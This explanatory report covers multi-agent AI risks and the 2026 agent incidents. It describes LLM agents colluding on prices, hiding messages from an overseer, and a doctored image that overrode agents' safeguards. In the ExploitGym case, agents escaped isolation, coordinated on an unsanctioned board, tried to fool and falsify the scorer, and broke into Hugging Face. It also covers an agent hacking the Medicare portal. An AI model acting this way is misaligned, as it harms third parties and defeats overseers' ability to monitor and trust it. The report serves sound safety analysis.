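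A single agent that takes 50 steps faces the same odds. Dividing the work among agents adds another problem, because each agent tends to assume that what it receives is correct. An agent that reads "approved" on a form can't see that the approval came from a misread scan three steps earlier. But checks help a great deal. If a checker fixes nine out of ten errors after every step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chain succeeds about 95% of the time.

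Hammond and colleagues measured a decay of this kind in 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and answered the same ten factual questions about the text after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost at least 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor looking at one version might not notice. A newer model would probably do better, and some of the loss may come from the styles themselves, since a humorous version for teenagers would reasonably omit some facts.

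Attackers can also exploit these connections. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image carried instructions that overrode an agent's safeguards, and agents passed it on in their routine exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of rounds needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, for instance, one infected agent becomes about a million in 20 rounds.

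### When every checker has the same blind spot

A company might have ten agents check every result. If each misses 1% of errors and their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same error is 0.01^10, or one in 100 quintillion. But if the ten are copies of one model and all miss the same errors, 1% of errors get through, the same as with a single agent.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If one tenth of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, and the rest are independent, two checkers together miss about 0.108% of errors, and ten still miss 0.1%. The second checker catches most of the errors the first one misses, but the other eight catch very few more.

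Different language models make some of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If each model had missed a random half of the questions, there would almost certainly have been no question that all of them missed. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answers. Each question had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among these at random, the most popular one would have been chosen by about 23% of them. Instead, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on each of six others. Some of this agreement may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

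Buying models from different companies does not fully prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a Google model with one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated connection to Google. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

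When models make the same mistakes, a group vote can be less accurate than the group's best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the others. The paper recommends improving individual models or tying answers to source documents over seeking consensus. For safety checks too, a person, a calculator or a database look-up is likely to provide a more useful second opinion than another copy of the model.

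### Why price collusion can last

Unlike shared blind spots, collusion requires cooperation, and economists have a standard calculation for when it can last. For example, two shops might sell similar products and set new prices every week. If both keep prices high, each earns 10 a week (C, for colluding). If both compete, each earns 6 (N). If one undercuts the other's high price, it earns 15 that week (D, for defecting), but then the other cuts its price too, and both earn 6 a week from then on.

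Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the shop values future profit. Let w be the value today of one unit of profit next week. Keeping prices high forever is worth C/(1 − w), and undercutting is worth D + wN/(1 − w). Colluding is at least as good as undercutting when

w ≥ (D − C)/(D − N) = (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) ≈ 0.56

At w = 0.5, undercutting wins by 21 to 20. At w = 0.6, colluding wins by 25 to 24.

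Pricing software makes this condition easier to meet because it shortens the wait for retaliation. Programs can respond to a price cut within minutes, and at an interest rate of 5% a year, even a unit of profit a week away is worth about 0.999 today. More competitors make the condition harder to meet. If four shops share the same customers, C falls to 5 and N to 3, while an undercutter may still earn 15, so the threshold rises to 0.83.

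The calculation shows when collusion can survive, but not how sellers who never speak to each other would start colluding. Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would do so. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell it to cooperate or retaliate, or that its rival was an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

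Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions for pricing agents, with 21 runs each. One set repeatedly emphasized protecting profits, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The competitive price would have been 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets. They averaged about 1.69 when the instructions mentioned undercutting and were higher still when the instructions stressed profit, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price. Sellers who give agents such instructions might therefore raise prices without intending to collude.

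To find out why, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Agents given this sentence set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which mentioned price wars in only 239 of 88,419 sentences. On average, the agents also responded to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. This punishment was milder than the permanent one in the calculation.

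In another test that bears directly on w, Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which ought to weaken collusion. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents may not reason as the theory assumes, but they also weren't told how much less later profit was worth, so an agent with a w of 0.99 could have followed the instruction and still colluded.

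### How far the pricing results extend

The original experiment used a model that is now very old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit, and the average price was 1.79. So greater general ability hadn't removed the tendency. They also report it, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Models can collude on more than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and they divided the market between them.

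The number of sellers matters a great deal. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran markets with two to five agents, ten times for each size, for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents used a comparatively small DeepSeek model:

| Sellers | Average rounds until lasting collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | none within 1,000 rounds |

This fits both the higher threshold for larger groups and the German petrol data, where the effect was strongest with two competitors. Markets with many independent sellers may be fairly safe. But local markets often have only two or three sellers, and five shops that use the same pricing service may behave more like one seller than five.

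Competition between users could also undermine collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sets of instructions to opposing agents, the agent reminded about undercutting earned more than its rival. Sellers who notice this have a reason to choose more aggressive instructions. That would lower prices, although in the experiments they stayed above the competitive level. Market rules can also help. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found larger minimum steps between prices can obstruct collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) sets out how measures used against human cartels might apply to AI agents.

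The markets in these price-setting experiments were all far simpler than real ones. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that real agents may also be able to communicate with each other, which theirs could not. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulated vending-machine market in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

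### Coordination that nobody asked for

When agents fail together, it matters a lot what people told them to do. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers instructed a model to hide a message in innocent-looking text for a second model to read while an equally capable overseer watched. Without any special training, GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. These results should worry anyone who plans to monitor agents by reading their messages, but they measure ability and are weak evidence of what agents do when nobody asks them to hide anything.

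Fish and colleagues asked their agents to seek profit, and the agents coordinated without being asked because coordination was profitable. The same is probably true of the petrol algorithms and the vending agents. Rewards don't fully explain coordination, however, because models also seem to differ in how readily they cooperate. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of models played a cooperation game over many generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. A disposition to cooperate is welcome when agents share a fishing lake, but it might keep prices high in a market.

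Coordination that neither instructions nor rewards explain is harder to find. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, seemed a promising place to look. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta later bought it. Its home page eventually showed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). That is about one post for every two agents, so a large share of them had never started a discussion.

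Feng and colleagues followed 148,000 of these agents for a month and found that they converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced them, even across community boundaries. A study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that attention was far more concentrated than in human social systems, with 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes.

This probably did not happen unprompted. Moltbook rewards agents with reputation points, and language models were trained on enough human forums to imitate how people post. People may also have been involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, but agents can have human operators. The security company Wiz called it "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control" in a report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). An alarming post could therefore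 come from a model's own tendencies, its owner's instructions or an intruder, and readers cannot tell which.

The uncertainty matters because many of the same agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. Suppose an agent picks up a harmful instruction on the site and follows it in its owner's email account. If a person planted the instruction, the remedy is better security. If the agent was trying to get upvotes, the site needs different incentives. If neither explains it, the developer has to examine the model.

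### Could a group become more capable than its members?

Groups may also succeed at things that none of their members can do alone. The Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as such a group, which it calls "patchwork AGI".

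The argument starts from the observation that AI models are very good at some hard problems and poor at some easy ones. Developers give agents different tools and scaffolding, which makes the agents specialists. The best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialists. Common protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents use tools and pass work to each other. Once delegation is cheap enough, a coordinating agent could send each part of a job to whichever agent does it best. The network might then cover every kind of task, although no single agent does.

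No developer would have built such a system as a whole, so none would have tested it. It might emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better agent to coordinate the others, and people might not recognise it at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

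In Tomašev and colleagues' main illustration, one agent gathers company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes a financial report. A single good agent with a browser and a code editor can probably do all of this today, so the example shows a division of labour more than a new ability. Part of their case is also out of date. They wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at a 50% success rate. The more a single model can do, the less reason there is to expect a patchwork of agents to reach general intelligence first. Their argument from cost still holds, however.

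Choosing among the members is a bigger difficulty. The 15 models tested on Colombian law had complementary knowledge, as the patchwork argument requires, since at least one of them was right on 98.4% of the questions. To reach that score, a coordinator would have to pick a model that was right on each of those questions, which is nearly as hard as knowing the answer. Simple voting did worse than the best model alone. Errors would also accumulate over long chains of delegation.

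The argument is stronger where the group can test its results. Hammond and colleagues describe how separate systems for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals could together design dangerous compounds far beyond what any one of them could design alone. The coordinator doesn't have to identify the right suggestion in advance, because it can try them and keep what works. Group-level capability may therefore appear first in a few fields where results can be tested, well before AGI.

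Tomašev and colleagues say that their framework concerns a future network, not today's agents. A fair test of whether a group can do more than its best member would give both the same tools and computing budget, then look for tasks that only the group completes. Counting the agents on Moltbook, or the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, doesn't answer that question.

They note that copies of one model can coordinate more easily and are less likely to work against each other. But using copies could also weaken the layers of defence they propose, from market rules to monitoring, because layers protect well only if they don't fail for the same reasons. If the agents and their monitors run on the same model, a shared blind spot could defeat several layers at once.

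### Are these ordinary software faults?

A sceptic could say that much of this is ordinary software failure. Websites had security lapses like the exposed Moltbook database long before they had agents. The textbook's $24 million price came from two simple rules with no upper limit. Engineers have known for decades that long chains break and that identical backups fail together. Their remedies are to check every input, limit what a program may do, and use different kinds of backup. Hammond and colleagues partly agree, attributing some group risks to agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than to their goals. The sceptic would conclude that regulators should insist on good engineering and not wait for a theory of multi-agent risk.

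This accounts well for most of the failures that have happened outside laboratories, but less well for collusion. The pricing agents followed their instructions and their code had no faults, so engineers had nothing to repair. An inflated price also doesn't produce an error message. Better models should reduce miscoordination, but Hammond and colleagues warn that they may make conflict and collusion worse.

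Financial markets show both the value of ordinary engineering and its limits. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs drove trading volume to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues report that later research concluded these programs didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The programs acted much faster than people could respond, but a temporary halt in trading interrupted them.

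An exchange can halt trading because the orders pass through it, but agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no such common point. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses building separate "sandbox" markets for agents, with controlled links to the human economy, but predicts that by default agents will join the existing economy. If agents from different companies start causing harm together there, each company can stop only its own agents.

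## What happened in the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents, all run by OpenAI, together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills at the time. Two detailed accounts were published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

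### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes if it uses the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks, to see the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use, but with more safeguards.

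Many of the tasks appear to have no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended attack can't work on 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it gave some agents enough budget to run for days. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone and offline, but many got past the controls meant to isolate them.

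On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service that other agents also used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board. Impossible tasks seem to have led agents to use the board, because the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

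The agents soon divided up the work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Others recruited agents with little budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but inform the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They didn't run a comparison, and they admit that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The sacrificial experiments are still a convincing example, because an agent that wrecks its own run can't use what it learns.

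### The apparent motive

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents behind the attack had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes agents trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, however, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

By then the agents already had a way to get the answers. They had developed a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But agents had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer in the records of other runs stored there. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so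 the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The difference between the two explanations matters for prevention. A developer can try to keep a test's answers secret, but agents that target the scoring could undermine any test, including those used to decide which safeguards a model needs. These agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own runs. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked entries, though all the fakes they found were small trials.

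The evidence about motive comes mostly from chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. Such text can mislead, but here the agents wrote quite openly about deceiving the scorer, and apparently didn't expect the scorer to read it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the others on the board. At least one agent described another's activity on Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

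Training explains some of this behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that cheating had become more common over time. Successful cheats had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to cheat again. Agents had also been leaving each other messages on internal systems since May. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly constant during training, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

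### Who noticed, and what stopped the attack

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They ran code on 41 server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

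Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through monitoring that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. It reported the attack to the police and made it public on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download.

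According to the same disclosure, the attacking agents ran without safety filters, but such filters hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. When it first tried leading commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers instead.

Most of the agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Neither account describes anyone at OpenAI deciding to stop the attack.

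On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Two days later, an alert showed agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company began stopping the ExploitGym runs. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learnt that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. By then, someone had alerted the FBI, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

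OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it shouldn't have had. The same day, agents in an unrelated project used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
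- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the message board in early July. Its staff had seen enough to be worried, but the information didn't reach people who both understood it and could halt the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but monitoring is easier to design for a known attack than for a future one.

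### How much the investigation could establish

METR's outside investigation is unusually detailed, and OpenAI gave it generous access to data. But OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions and could remove non-public information. The questions didn't cover the company's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour arose in training, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of those matters. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

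The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, so the previous section's warning about copies that share a blind spot applies here. Wijk and colleagues noticed that their agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deceptive.

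The basic numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages on the board to the agents that sent them, and they estimate that their transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. Their account of why the agents acted is less certain. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

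### The Medicare portal and other Australian sites

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of past training and evaluation runs for similar cases. It found one from 18 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

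OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learnt of the breach nine days after the email.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. The agency had depended entirely on OpenAI to find and report the breach.

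OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It has also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day.

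AI companies can notify governments much faster. Kwon told the hearing that the week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The Australian government has set up a task force and is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law.

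### Breaches by Anthropic's models

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, along with an internal model, had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. It attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic was reviewing its own records.

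Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also used improvised message boards, and cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

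### How long it took to tell anyone

The numbers in brackets are days since the breach began. Blank cells mark dates that aren't publicly established.

| Incident | Breach began | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 16 July by Hugging Face (5), 21 July by OpenAI (10) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August (at most 55) | 10 September (84) | late September (at least 97) |
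| New South Wales government | | | within 48 hours (at most 2) | |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | April or later | | | 30 July |

The public heard about the Hugging Face attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach, then waited at least 29 more before telling Services Australia. Better monitoring could shorten the time to detection, but OpenAI chose to wait before notifying the agency. Kwon said that the company would now notify those affected even when it had only partial information.

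Late notice also harmed some victims more than others. Hugging Face's security team found the intruders itself, so OpenAI's delay mainly left it guessing who they were. Services Australia didn't know it had a problem, so its portal stayed vulnerable as long as nobody told it.

### Were these only tests?

Developers can fairly object that these incidents reveal little about the products people use. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), emphasizes that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its models in ordinary products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's explanation was misconfiguration, which also points to faults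 in the test set-up that engineers can fix.

These circumstances are relevant, but the agents still reached live systems. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials even though its attackers were agents taking a test. The conditions were not unusual either. Developers switch off safeguards whenever they want to measure a new model's full abilities, so the same danger returns with each new model. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare and unexpected combination of events. That may be true of an attack by 700 agents, but OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access, which is too many to call such access rare.

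A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are very many agents. By a rough calculation, it would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have found one another, and the attack would then have failed. But finding the credentials and first getting inside each took only one agent.

The Medicare case is harder to attribute to the agent's task, though it did much less damage. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so it is perhaps unsurprising that some hacked targets they weren't supposed to. The Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, of the kind customers give agents every day, and it broke into a government portal when it couldn't get the data legitimately. OpenAI says this happened during an evaluation, and the agent lacked the safeguards of public models, but it is still the closest of these cases to everyday use.

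The incidents provide uneven evidence about the two risks discussed here. The Hugging Face attack is a clear case of harmful coordination between agents, and by far the largest on public record. In the Medicare breach, one agent acted alone, and nothing published about Anthropic's three breaches suggests that agents worked together. All of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from one developer, and most came from the same model, so the attack can't show how agents from rival companies would interact.

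None of the cases shows recursive self-improvement. The agents were trying to pass a test or finish an assignment, and none built a better model. But the attack shows how a fault can build up during development. The agents that set up the board in July ran on a model trained while earlier agents were already using an unauthorised board, and its training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. OpenAI stopped all work on the model on 25 July, and also stopped work on the models derived from it. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine whether the model would otherwise have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for later models.

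## What AI companies promise about automated AI research

Whether a company slows down after something like the Hugging Face attack depends largely on rules it wrote itself. Under most frontier developers' safety policies, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's treatment of its model GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking capability, High and Critical, and had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. In September it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

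Experts don't always agree on when a model has reached such a threshold. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that to count as Critical, a model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

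Automated AI research fits the scheme less well than hacking. A company can keep a model's hacking skills from most customers, but the people who use a model to speed up AI research are mainly the company's own staff, and the risk comes from what they build with it. Limits on customers therefore don't help much.

### Three companies' thresholds

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. In May, OpenAI (2026) called its framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules, so its thresholds may change.

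| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: as useful to every researcher as a good mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with the past, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
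| Measurement | Trend in overall capabilities, plus judgement about the cause | Capability tests and expert judgement | Tests meant to give early warning |
| Consequence | More security, monitoring and alignment checks; delay only in certain competitive situations | High: stronger security. Critical: development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
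| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

A company would reach Anthropic's threshold if AI doubled its pace, but OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's measure is easier to observe, since anyone with the company's records can compare the time between models with the time in 2024. But it doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of more chips and staff.

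In all three cases the company judges itself. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.5. Outside organisations had assessed the model's biological and hacking abilities. The critique also says that OpenAI never defined the safeguards a Critical model would need. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the condition for starting again has been met, which makes the promise to stop hard to check.

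### What would count as doubling

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research several times and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the current version, three things have to be true for the pace to count as doubled:

- Overall capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. They must also improve twice as fast as in the best earlier stretch without such help, lasting at least three model generations.
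- It is plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold a year. At double the pace, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the pace, because of the bottlenecks described earlier.

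Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some capability index, and this year they gained 32, more than double the old pace. But the company also bought more chips and hired more people, so it might have gained 18 points without AI. It would then need 36 points to meet the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. If it would have gained only 15 without AI, 32 is enough. The result depends on how much the company would have gained this year without its AI tools, which can't be observed directly because the company used them.

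None of the ways to estimate the missing number is very good. Extending the old trend assumes that nothing else changed. Surveys measure how much faster people feel they are working. The company could take AI away from some randomly chosen teams, but it would lose months of their work, and those teams would still benefit from discoveries that other teams made with AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to filling the gap. Its estimates, described earlier, are that the pace with AI was 1.9 times the old pace, and they imply that it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. But across METR's confidence interval, the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.1, so a doubling is within the range.

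In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold isn't met if overall progress stays constant or slows, however much AI contributes. In the example, the company might run out of easy ideas and gain only 7 points a year without AI, while AI keeps the gain at 15. Anthropic reasons that such a trend will probably continue rather than accelerate. This makes sense if the aim is to detect an explosion, but more than half of the company's progress would then come from AI, and its staff might already have trouble following the work.

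### The threshold is met, but by which model?

For months Anthropic found it hard to tell whether it had reached its own threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted (Anthropic, 2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

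Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public, and its statements to investors changed quickly. On 2 November it warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, but it had not designated any current model, including Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as exceeding it. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

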